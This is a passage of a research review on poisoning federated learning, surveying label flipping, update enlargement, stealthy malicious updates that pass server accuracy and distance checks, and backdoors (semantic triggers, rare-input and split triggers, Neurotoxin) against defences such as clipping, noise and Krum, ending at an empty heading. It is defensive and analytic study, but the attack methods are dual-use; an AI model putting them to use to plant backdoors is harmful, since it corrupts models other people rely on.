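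| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Attack success with FedAvg | Overall accuracy with FedAvg | Attack success with FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% | 97.8% |

Three attackers who held most of the circles did more damage than five who held a fifth of them. The five had no measurable effect, since the model mistook 0.6% of circles for donuts even without an attack. When every client was malicious, almost all the lost accuracy came from circles. They made up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying 97.8% of them should lower accuracy by 9.8 points, and it fell by 9.7.

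FLTrust is a form of robust aggregation in which the server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own. It stopped the attack when three of the ten clients were malicious, but not when all ten were. The server used 1,000 clean images left over from earlier central training, which many federations would not have.

Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that averaging favours the false label only when most of the class's examples carry it. This is not a general rule, because Tolpegin and colleagues' attack on the dog class destroyed recall with only 40% of the labels flipped. Differences between the two set-ups could explain the results. In the sketch experiment, clients trained only the last layer of a model already 97.7% accurate, and all of them took part in every round. Tolpegin and colleagues trained the whole network and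 drew only five clients per round, so malicious clients were sometimes in the majority.

### Finding the clients that flip labels

Tolpegin and colleagues detect malicious updates using the final layer of the network, which has one output for each class. From each update, the server extracts the changes to the parameters connected to the source class's output. It collects these over many rounds, puts them on a common scale and reduces each to two numbers with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. When plotted, the malicious updates form a separate cluster from the honest ones, even when only 2% of clients are malicious. If the server doesn't know the source class, it repeats the analysis for every class.

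The evidence for this method is a set of plots, with no detection rate or count of honest clients wrongly flagged. The method also requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A more basic problem is that the clients had IID data, so honest updates resembled one another.

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) tests how LFighter, a later defence that also looks for clusters in the output layer, performs when client data differ. Attackers made up 40% of the clients and swapped labels in pairs across all ten classes, a broader attack than mislabelling one class. On CIFAR-10, LFighter found every attacker when the data were IID, but only 46% when 20 clients held uneven shares of each class.

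In Rahman and colleagues' defence, each client reports how many examples of each class it has and how many of them the current model classifies correctly. The server uses these reports to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, and from that the accuracy expected on each client's mix of classes. A client with flipped labels reports lower accuracy than expected, because the model's correct answers don't match its false labels. The server also compares the directions of the clients' final-layer updates.

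With the same uneven data, this defence found every attacker without excluding an honest client, and accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 44.2% for plain averaging. But when the data were very uneven and attackers reported results on their original labels, it detected only one of 24 attackers over three runs. In that case, attackers held most of the data for some classes, so the server's estimate of what to expect came largely from their reports. The attack was also weak when only 10% of clients were malicious, with accuracy of 74.3% without the defence and 74.1% with it.

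Small amounts of poisoning may be especially hard to detect. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) analyses label flipping against networks that generate images of a requested class. To a first approximation, the harm grows in proportion to the amount of poisoning, while the most natural warning sign, the difference between the generated and true target class, grows with the square of that amount. Halving the poisoning would therefore halve the harm but reduce the warning sign to a quarter of its size.

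### Enlarging an update

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues gave the attacker a single client and a narrower goal. In their main test, the attacker tried to make the model label one particular Fashion-MNIST picture of a sandal as a sneaker. All ten clients had IID data and took part in every round.

False labels alone did not work. The malicious client added 1,000 copies of the sandal labelled as a sneaker to its training data, and the global model still classified the picture correctly. This is compatible with Tolpegin and colleagues' results, where making a tenth of the clients malicious lowered the source class's recall by between 2 and 16 points, too little to reliably change the label of a chosen picture.

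The attack fails because averaging over ten equal clients divides the malicious client's change by ten. If training on the false label would raise a parameter by 0.12, the average rises by only 0.012. But if the client multiplies its change by ten and sends 1.2, the average rises by the intended 0.12.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give a more general rule, in which the server multiplies the updates by a server learning rate:

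$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

Here $N$ is the number of clients in the whole federation, $S_t$ is the set selected in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s update and $\eta$ is the server learning rate. If the attacker wants the model to change by $d$, it sends $\frac{N}{\eta} d$. The new model is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + d + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{\text{honest } k} \Delta_k$$

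If a round has $m$ clients and $\eta = N/m$, the rule becomes an ordinary average and the scaling factor is $m$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 100 clients, ten per round, and $\eta = 1$ on CIFAR-10, so their factor was 100 instead of 10. For clients with unequal amounts of data, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the factor as the total number of examples in the round divided by the number the attacker has.

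The attacker gets the change it wants only if the last term in the equation is small. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this term shrinks as the model converges because honest updates start to cancel. In the earlier case of three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples, the attacker is the smallest client and wants to move the parameter from 0.50 to 0.90. It holds a tenth of the data, so it multiplies its change of 0.40 by ten and sends a local value of 4.50. The new global value is 0.1 × 4.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.87, which is 0.03 short because the honest updates did not cancel. They also did not cancel in the experiments of *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), where the attacker used an adjustable factor between 1 and the number of clients.

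Bhagoji and colleagues attacked before the model had converged. Their attacker retrained every round and multiplied its update by ten, and the model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker reached 0.63 in round 2 and 0.99 in round 4. When the attacker also used the previous round to predict the honest clients' combined update, and started its training from the predicted model, confidence in round 2 rose to 0.82.

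The global model remained accurate on other images. Misclassifying one sandal among Fashion-MNIST's 10,000 test images lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points and recall on sandals by 0.1 percentage points, so even measuring each class separately would not reveal this attack.

### Hiding the enlarged update

A server that inspects individual updates could still catch the attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues consider two checks: the server can apply each update on its own and test the resulting model on validation images, or it can measure how far each update is from all the others. Both checks detect the simple attack.

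The attacker can therefore train for stealth as well as for the wrong label:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{own}} + \rho \lVert \delta - \bar{\delta} \rVert_2$$

Here $\delta$ is the malicious update. $L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss for labelling the sandal as a sneaker, and $L_{\text{own}}$ is the ordinary loss on the client's correctly labelled data, which keeps the model accurate. The last term keeps $\delta$ close to $\bar{\delta}$, the honest clients' combined update from the previous round. The factor λ enlarges only the part of the update that serves the attack. With ten clients, λ was 10 and ρ was 0.0001. With these terms, the update passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, meaning that the model's accuracy with the update was within ten points of its accuracy without it.

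Alternating between the two goals worked better. The attacker takes a step towards the wrong label, enlarges it, and then takes ten steps to restore accuracy and move closer to the honest updates. It repeats this cycle several times before sending its update. The update passed the accuracy check, and its distances from the other updates overlapped with the distances between honest updates.

Stealth slowed the attack. Bhagoji and colleagues report that the global model's confidence in the wrong label was 0.17 in round 2, 0.34 in round 3 and 0.88 in round 4, although they describe the model as highly confident from round 2. When the attacker predicted the honest updates, these figures rose to 0.47, 0.89 and 1.0.

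When ten of the 100 clients were chosen at random each round, the malicious client took part only occasionally. The error disappeared in some rounds when only honest clients contributed, but it was present at the end of training. The attack was also harder to hide, because each client had about 600 images instead of 6,000, so the attacker had less data to keep its model accurate.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the attacker must take part in every round to keep the error in the model, that the method changes the label of only one random picture, and that it doesn't converge on large networks. The 100-client test suggests that "every round" is too strong, but it supports the point that the error fades. Bhagoji and colleagues did try ten pictures at once. The simple attack then damaged the model's overall accuracy, while the alternating version did not. They say that Bagdasaryan and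 colleagues' approach, which enlarges the whole update, is ineffective before the model has converged.

### Robust aggregation and limits on size

Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked two forms of robust aggregation with ten clients. One of them, Krum, uses only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. The attacker had no averaging to overcome, so it only doubled its target step. When the attacker used the alternating method, Krum picked the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model learned the wrong label while remaining accurate. Krum picked the simple attack's update in 34 rounds, but that attack ruined the model's accuracy.

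The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. Against it, the simple attack without enlargement achieved a confidence of nearly 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, but the alternating attack failed. Neither version therefore achieved its full aim against both defences. The successes also involved a single picture, so they don't show that the same defences would fail to protect a whole class.

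A limit on the size of updates is a more direct answer to scaling. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes a server that shrinks any update longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta}{\max(1, \lVert \Delta \rVert_2 / M)}$$

Suppose the attacker wants to move the model a distance of 0.3 and there are ten equally weighted clients. Averaging divides each update by ten, so the attacker sends an update of length 3. If $M$ is 0.5, the server shrinks the update to length 0.5, and averaging reduces it to 0.05. This is a sixth of the change the attacker wanted, so it has to repeat the attack over several rounds while updates from honest clients move the model back.

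According to *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), such a limit is necessary against extreme updates like Bhagoji and colleagues' but not sufficient. An attacker can still send updates of exactly the permitted length. Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022) write in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis* that an attacker who doesn't know the limit can estimate a safe length by training some of its clients honestly and measuring their updates.

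They also show how an attacker can succeed with a smaller change. A spammer, for instance, wants a filter to stop recognising spam but doesn't care what label the messages get instead. The attacker can then choose the target class whose average internal representation in the network is closest to that of the source class, which should require a smaller update. In tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, choosing the target this way made the attack up to 1.8 times as effective when the attacker had only a 1% chance of taking part in each round.

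## Planting a backdoor

A backdoor causes an error on every input that carries its trigger, unlike the attack by Bhagoji and colleagues that made a model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Four papers from 2018 to 2020 reach different conclusions about how easily a client can plant a backdoor and how easily a server can prevent it. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how often attackers take part and whether honest clients also hold examples of the trigger.

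### Cars labelled as birds

Bagdasaryan and colleagues wanted a CIFAR-10 model to label certain cars as birds. They tried three triggers that already occur in the dataset: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21 images) and a wall with vertical stripes behind the car (12 images). They call these semantic triggers because the feature is part of the scene. An attacker who uses a pixel pattern instead, such as a white bar in one corner, has to add it to every picture before the model classifies it.

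A semantic backdoor uses a naturally occurring feature as its trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. Suppose an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker can't edit the pictures that each car's camera takes, and altering hundreds of billboards would be conspicuous. Neither is necessary with a semantic backdoor, because every billboard that carries the advertisement already works as a trigger.

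The malicious client trains on mixed data so the model learns to tell trigger images from ordinary ones. In each batch of 64, Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 trigger images labelled "bird" and left the other images correctly labelled. They added a little noise to the trigger images to help the model generalise. The client made six passes over its data instead of the honest clients' two, but began with half their learning rate and cut it tenfold every two passes. Small steps keep the poisoned model close to the global one, which helps the backdoor survive later training. The client then multiplied its update by 100 to cancel the averaging, so its model roughly replaced the global one.

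One malicious client planted the backdoor in a single round. The attack success rate rose immediately to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy, while the same poisoned data planted no backdoor when the client did not enlarge its update. The success rate fell gradually over the next 95 rounds, with an early drop and recovery that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute to the attacker's small training steps. Most models very close to the poisoned one lack the backdoor, so honest training first moves the global model away from the poisoned one, but often leads later to another model that has the backdoor.

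The near-perfect score comes from very few photographs. For each trigger, Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three images from the attacker's training and tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. The score shows that the model learned more than the exact training pictures, but three photographs of green cars are too few to show how it would treat green cars in general.

An attacker who controls several clients can repeat the attack whenever the server picks one of them. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and enlarged their updates planted the backdoor as effectively as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data. There were 100 clients, so 1% was a single client, which the server picked about once in ten rounds.

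The attack also worked with a pixel pattern, but the attacker then needed 20,000 correctly labelled images to keep the model from classifying almost every image as a bird. That is 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while an honest client in this experiment trained on only 640 images.

### Steering word suggestions

The second experiment used a model that predicts the next word, as a phone keyboard does. The clients were 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a phrase with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The malicious client replaced the ends of ordinary text sequences with the full target sentence and computed the loss only on the last word. This taught the model that completion and changed little else. In another test, a single update planted ten such sentences, each with a success rate of at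 least 90%, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

The attack reached an average success rate of 50% with only eight malicious clients among 80,000, in a task where the model predicts ordinary words correctly at most 20% of the time. The size of its advantage over plain data poisoning is less clear, because the paper gives two figures for the number of malicious clients that data poisoning needs. The introduction gives 400, but the results section gives 2.5% of all clients, which would be 2,000.

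Rare phrases made the longest-lasting backdoors. About 94% of this model's parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text. If few honest clients write about Astoria, few of them overwrite the backdoor. The "like driving Jeep" backdoor faded sooner because "like driving" is a common phrase, but it still worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted early in training also disappear quickly, because all clients are then pushing the model towards the same common patterns, and these large shared changes erase the backdoor.

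Backdoors with rare trigger phrases also need smaller updates. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker sent an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. A backdoor with an unusual trigger and a common answer is therefore the hardest to stop by limiting the size of updates.

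### Limits on update size and weak noise

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested how well such limits work. They divided handwritten digits from EMNIST by writer among 3,383 clients, with about 100 images each, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker chose some of the writers and tried to make the model read their 7s as 1s. The trigger was in effect those writers' handwriting styles, since the attack did not require the model to misread other people's 7s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted images.

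The attack's success depended heavily on the share of malicious clients. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues compared shares of 3.3% and 0.33%, which they also simulated by placing one attacker in every round or in every tenth round. The attack weakened as the share fell below 1%. They note that a realistic phone application might have ten million users, so 1% would mean 100,000 compromised phones. The attack also became harder as the number of chosen writers rose from 10 to 50, because the model had to learn more exceptions and more honest clients could correct them.

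The server then shrank every update longer than a limit. One attacker took part in every round, knew the limit, and trained within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but limits of 5 and 10 did not stop it. With 30 equally weighted clients, an update of length 3 can move the average by only 0.1.

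A limit of 5 helped once the server also added a little Gaussian noise, which blurs small, precise changes to the model. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues call this weak differential privacy, because the noise is too small to protect privacy. They give no method for choosing the limit or the noise, and a server operator who had never seen the attack could easily have chosen a limit of 5 without noise. The amount of noise is also unclear, because the paper gives 0.025 as a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another.

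*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to text. On EMNIST, the backdoor's success rate was about 88% without a defence and 16% with a limit of 5 plus noise. On Reddit, three backdoors still had success rates of about 60% to 70% with a limit of 10. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative, the rate was 43% with a limit of 15, and adding noise reduced it only to 35%.

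Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also found that text backdoors could survive clipping and noise. In their test with 1,000 clients per round, the attack stayed effective for some sentences when at least 5% of the clients in a round were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Five of the ten sentences needed updates longer than 15, the limit in part of the test. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* reached a more favourable verdict on these defences, but it used a single dataset of digits, on which an accurate model is easy to train even with tight limits.

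Limits on size are attractive because the server doesn't have to judge what an update contains. But they are hard to combine with secure aggregation, because someone must check the size of each update before the server adds them together. Clients can prove cryptographically that their updates are within the limit, but Sun, Kairouz and colleagues describe doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

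### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied in *Attack of the Tails* with what they call edge-case backdoors. The attacker chooses inputs that ordinary data rarely or never include. Formally, every chosen input $x$ satisfies

$$P_X(x) \le p$$

for some small $p$ above zero, where $P_X$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. An attacker who can't tell how rare an image is can estimate it from the network's second-to-last layer, by checking whether the image produces values unlike those of ordinary images.

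| Data | Clients (per round) | Rare inputs | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (10) | People in certain ethnic dress | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment140 | 1,948 (10) | Favourable tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit | 80,000 (100) | Phrases about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

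Rare inputs help the attacker because honest clients have few or no correctly labelled examples of them to undo the damage, so a small change to the model can accumulate over many rounds. The simplest version of the attack poisons only the client's data. That data must mix rare images with others, because too few rare images had little effect and training only on rare images also worked badly.

A stronger version controls the size of the update during training. After some training, the client checks how far its model $w_i$ is from the global model $w$. If the distance exceeds a budget $\delta$, it pulls the model back:

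$$w_i \leftarrow w + \delta\,\frac{w_i - w}{\lVert w_i - w \rVert}$$

The client shrinks its update to fit within the permitted distance $\delta$, then continues training from there. Suppose $\delta$ is 2 and the client's model has moved a distance of 5. If the client sent this update unchanged, the server would shrink it to 2 and might destroy the backdoor. By shrinking it first and training again, the client can look for a model within the permitted distance that still contains the backdoor. The strongest version of the attack also enlarges the final update, but only up to $\delta$.

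All five backdoors succeeded without a defence. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and Sentiment140, with one attacker in every tenth round. With a well-chosen size limit, the attacks that control the size of the update got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several of the updates closest to their neighbours) and RFA (which takes a kind of median of whole updates). Krum even helped the attacker, because when it chose the malicious update it discarded all the honest ones. Attacks that only poisoned the data got past clipping and RFA, but on CIFAR-10 they failed against Krum and Multi-Krum. On Sentiment140's tweets, they got past Multi-Krum but not Krum.

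The clipping result seriously challenges the earlier paper. On EMNIST, the server used a limit of 2, tighter than the 3 that had stopped the attack on 7s, and the attacker appeared a tenth as often. The networks differed, so the limits aren't strictly comparable. But the most important change was probably that honest clients held none of the Swedish 7s, whereas they had held correct versions of the 7s in the earlier experiment.

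The evidence on noise is more mixed. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues say their strongest attacks passed every defence, but they also observed that enough noise stops the backdoor. They object to noise because it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 overall, particularly on airplanes, and most of all on correctly labelled Southwest planes.

Krum has a similar drawback. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled images of Southwest Airlines planes, Krum never selected their updates. A server that rejects unusual updates can therefore exclude honest clients with unusual data, whom federated learning is supposed to include.

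Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also prove that vulnerability to evasion can imply vulnerability to backdoors. If a small change to an input can fool a network, then a suitable change to one layer's weights can fool it on the original input without changing its answers on ordinary examples. The proof requires the layer's responses to all the examples to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a fully connected layer would need at least 50,000 neurons. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a client could get the server to adopt them.

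### One trigger split among four clients

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, returned to pixel patterns and divided one trigger among several malicious clients. DBA stands for distributed backdoor attack. Their MNIST trigger consists of four white bars in the top-left corner of the image, each one pixel high and four wide. In this drawing, each letter is a white pixel and each dot is a pixel that the attacker leaves alone:

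```
AAAA..BBBB
..........
..........
CCCC..DDDD
```

Client A adds only bar A to some of its images and labels them "2". Clients B, C and D do the same with their own bars. No client trains on the complete pattern, but the attacker later feeds images with all four bars to the finished model. In the attack used for comparison, a single malicious client trains on the whole pattern.

Xie and colleagues used the same arrangement with larger bars on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They also used a table of Lending Club loans, where the clients were US states and the model predicted a loan's status. For the loans, three attackers split a trigger of six columns, each setting two columns to values slightly above their normal maximum.

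In one test, all the malicious clients took part in every round, and in another, each sent one enlarged update. The split trigger did better in both tests on all four datasets. On MNIST, 50 rounds after the enlarged updates, the split trigger still worked on 89% of images, compared with 21% for the single client's trigger. The split trigger also did better against two forms of robust aggregation. One, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. Against FoolsGold, the split attack had a success rate of 91.55% after 30 rounds on MNIST, compared with 2.91% for the single client's attack.

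The comparison was unfair, however. Xie and colleagues matched the total number of altered pixels, but they gave the split attack four malicious clients (three for the loans) and the other attack only one. On MNIST, this gave the split attack almost four times as much weight under the FoolsGold defence. Its four clients each received almost full weight, for a total of 3.98, while the single client received 1.00.

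In an appendix to the paper, the single client injects its trigger as many times as the group did, with proportionally fewer poisoned images per batch.

| Data | Malicious clients in the split attack | Better attack when the single client injected once | Better attack when it injected as often as the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | Split | Split |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Split | Single |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4 | Split | Single |
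| Loans | 3 | Split | Split |

When Xie and colleagues instead gave the single client a quarter of its data each time, the split trigger lasted longer on all three image datasets. They don't consider the repeated injections entirely fair, since one client attacks several times. Neither version tests four clients that all use the complete trigger, which would be the most useful comparison.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (*SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, 2026) ran that comparison as part of 875 simulated training runs. Going from one attacker to several raised the success rate every time, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when training was tuned equally for both attacks. When they recreated the enlarged updates on CIFAR-10, the success rate after 100 rounds was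 8.5 points higher with the split trigger than with one client that attacked once, much as Xie and colleagues had reported, and 22.8 points higher with four clients that each used the complete trigger. A single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

The effect of splitting also depended on how the bars were arranged. With the bars close together on CIFAR-10, splitting lowered success after 100 rounds by 9.6 points, but with one bar in each corner of the image, it raised success by 16.6 points. Xie and colleagues had instead found that bars in the corners worked badly, and attributed this to the distance between them. The results may differ because Xie and colleagues used enlarged updates and Lian and colleagues did not.

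Lian and colleagues also found that a model trained on separate bars doesn't learn them as one combined trigger. In such models, the best single bar typically worked 86% as well as all four together, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete pattern. A server that tests only for the complete pattern could therefore miss a smaller trigger that works nearly as well.

### Making backdoors last

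Honest clients erase a backdoor by accident when they adjust the parameters that hold it, so an attacker can make it last by using parameters that honest clients rarely change. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) does this with one extra line of code. The attacker uses the previous round's combined update to predict which parameters honest clients will change next, and avoids changing the ones that changed most.

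Suppose the last combined update to five parameters was (0.9, −0.7, 0.02, 0.01, −0.03). The attacker would put the backdoor in the last three and leave the first two, which changed the most, as they are. In a real network, most of the change falls on a small share of the parameters, so the attacker only needs to avoid a few per cent of them. Avoiding too many makes the backdoor harder to learn.

Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves before its success rate drops below 50%. In their main test, a model trained on Reddit text learned to complete sentences about people of certain nationalities with insults. The ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and the Neurotoxin version 67, even though the server clipped updates as tightly as it could without slowing training. Across their tasks, Neurotoxin more typically doubled the lifespan. The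 attackers took part in at least 40 rounds, so the results apply to backdoors that they had reinforced many times.

Later tests are less encouraging for Neurotoxin. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that Neurotoxin's original code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. It also reports that the attack's effect depended on whether the malicious clients shared a dataset. Malicious clients with different data avoid different parameters, which makes it more likely that one of them uses parameters honest clients need. Lian and colleagues found that a single attacker did worse with Neurotoxin than without it, though they had adapted the method and may not have tuned it as well as its inventors.

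In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give malicious clients overlapping parts of a trigger. A four-part trigger has 14 combinations of one to three parts, and each of 14 clients trains on a different one. Lian and colleagues cite success rates, 120 rounds after the attack, of 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on the traffic signs of GTSRB. In a similar attack on CIFAR-10, they found that using the combinations instead of giving all 14 clients the complete trigger raised the success rate by 9.1 points after 100 rounds. Using 14 attackers instead of one had raised it by 58.2 points, so most of the persistence came from the number of attackers.

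Persistence is also less well tested than claims about it suggest. Of 19 studies of coordinated backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 did not measure whether the backdoor still worked after the attackers stopped.

### When honest clients also have the trigger

In several of these experiments, only the attacker had examples of the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rearranged CIFAR-10 so that no honest client had a green car, a car with racing stripes or a car in front of a striped wall. They say the attack still works when honest clients have similar images, but that the model forgets the backdoor faster, though they don't say how much faster. Their evidence that one poisoned round can have a lasting effect on an image model therefore comes from experiments in which only the attacker had the feature. Their Reddit evidence depends less on this condition, because they didn't remove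 the trigger phrases from honest users' posts. Backdoors that used common phrases faded sooner.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested the assumption that only the attacker holds the rare examples. They gave the attacker all, half or a tenth of them and gave the rest, correctly labelled, to honest clients. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients received more of the examples, though it remained fairly strong when they held half. But the tests against clipping, Krum and the other defences used examples that only the attacker held, so the conclusion that rare-input backdoors evade these defences also depends on that assumption.

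In the EMNIST experiments on 7s, honest clients had correct examples throughout, so the results are stronger evidence about backdoors on familiar inputs than about those on rare ones. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* and *Attack of the Tails* can both be right, because limiting the size of updates can stop a backdoor that honest clients' training counteracts but fail to stop one that their training never corrects.

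All the results on split triggers assume that honest clients' images don't contain the trigger, such as a pattern of four white bars. This is realistic for pixel patterns, because the attacker can invent any pattern and check that it is unusual. An unusual pattern is especially easy to find on MNIST, because the outer edge of almost every image is black and honest clients don't need the pixels where the bars go. Xie and colleagues found that on MNIST their trigger worked much less well in the middle of the image, where the digit is.

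The assumption is hardest to defend for a natural feature that is common enough to be useful. An attacker gains little from a backdoor that only a few unusual planes can trigger, though it could still do serious harm to a small group of people. A more common feature would have a wider effect, but honest clients would probably have photographs of it too. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attack that uses image-editing software to add realistic features to photographs, such as black sunglasses on a person. This gives the attacker enough trigger images, but honest clients can still have correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses.

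### Attack and defence in 2025 and 2026

Dao and colleagues compared backdoors under the same conditions on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, where the clients are real writers. A tenth of the clients were malicious, and the server picked clients at random. The attack began after the model converged and lasted 300 rounds. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) over the last 30 rounds, with CIFAR-10 first and FEMNIST second.

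| Server's method | Fixed pattern | Split pattern | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 / 65.2 | 37.8 / 0.2 | 46.6 / 91.6 | 96.9 / 60.1 | 100 / 97.6 |
| Limit on update size | 48.9 / 66.9 | 9.5 / 0.2 | 46.8 / 93.8 | 90.0 / 64.7 | 100 / 98.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 / 0.2 | 1.8 / 0.1 | 32.5 / 96.5 | 31.9 / 3.4 | 100 / 100 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0.3 | 2.8 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 0.2 | 60.8 / 73.9 |

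A3FL and IBA are newer attacks that compute the trigger instead of choosing it by hand. The attacker uses the current global model to find a pattern or slight alteration that already pushes images towards the target label. Robust learning rate is a defence that tries to reverse the direction of malicious changes.

Limits on update size barely affected most of these attacks. They protect poorly against attackers who control a tenth of the clients and take part in many rounds, because those attackers don't need to enlarge their updates. The limits work very well against the original model replacement attack, in which malicious clients take part in only one round and enlarge their updates. On CIFAR-10, the limit reduced that attack's success from 99.4% to zero.

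Split triggers did worse than a fixed pattern with the same number of attackers, and on FEMNIST they failed completely. Dao and colleagues argue that the parts of a split trigger reinforce each other only when all the malicious clients take part together, as Xie and colleagues had arranged. When Dao's team imposed similar conditions, the split attack became stronger and lasted longer.

Their evidence that rare-input backdoors generally last longer than fixed patterns is less consistent than they suggest. On FEMNIST, with plain averaging, the rare-input backdoor stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack, compared with 48 for the fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10, the rare-input backdoor lasted 0 rounds by this measure and the fixed pattern 263. But the rare-input backdoor had never risen much above 50% on CIFAR-10, so the zero doesn't show that it was forgotten quickly.

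Neither Krum nor robust learning rate is dependable, although both look better in the table. In the one-round attack on CIFAR-10, Krum chose the enlarged updates, and the backdoor's success rate was 75.8%. With the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, robust learning rate held the success rate to an average of 11.3% at the end, but it had reached 100% at some point in the run, and a server could have released the model then.

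Lian and colleagues' results also show how much a defence's score depends on the test. Their test had four malicious clients out of 100, all using the complete trigger. Against clipping with noise, the attack's success rate was 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on MNIST. Against FLAME, which groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise, it was 27.7% on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues report 84.2% for the same defence and dataset, with a fixed trigger pattern. Their test had more than twice as many malicious clients, and each poisoned 20 images per batch instead of five.

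No defence that Dao and colleagues tested reliably stopped IBA, but part of the attack's success did not depend on a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, its trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. At that stage IBA was an evasion attack, so no check on clients' updates could have prevented it.

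## How often MNIST and CIFAR are used, and why

Researchers test most federated learning attacks and defences on MNIST, CIFAR or both. MNIST appears in 56% of the attack papers in one survey and 70% of the defence papers in another. Convenience is part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why MNIST remains more popular than equally convenient datasets.

### Attack papers up to 2021

The 48 papers reviewed in *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* date from 2016 to 2021. The reviewers searched Google Scholar, two publishers' libraries and a preprint server, read the titles in selected journals and conferences, and tracked the publications of well-known researchers. This gave them 756 papers to screen. They kept papers that discussed attacks on federated learning, including evaluations of known attacks, and excluded posters, duplicates, papers not in English and papers they could not get in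 full. They rejected most of the 756 because those papers mentioned attacks without contributing anything on the subject.

The 48 papers used 46 datasets: 24 of images, 17 of tabular records such as purchases, and 5 of text. Over 72% of the datasets appeared in only one paper, but 27 papers (56%) used MNIST and 22 (46%) used CIFAR. The review later gives MNIST's share as "more than 53%" instead of 56%. If each dataset is counted once for every paper that lists it, there are 132 uses, and MNIST and CIFAR account for about 37% of them.

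The review reports that most papers (41) used more than one dataset, and calls this good practice. However, a second dataset adds little variety if it resembles the first, and 15 papers (31%) used only simple or thumbnail-sized images. The data in 37 papers (77%) did not come divided by user, so the experimenters had to split it among simulated clients.

### Defence papers

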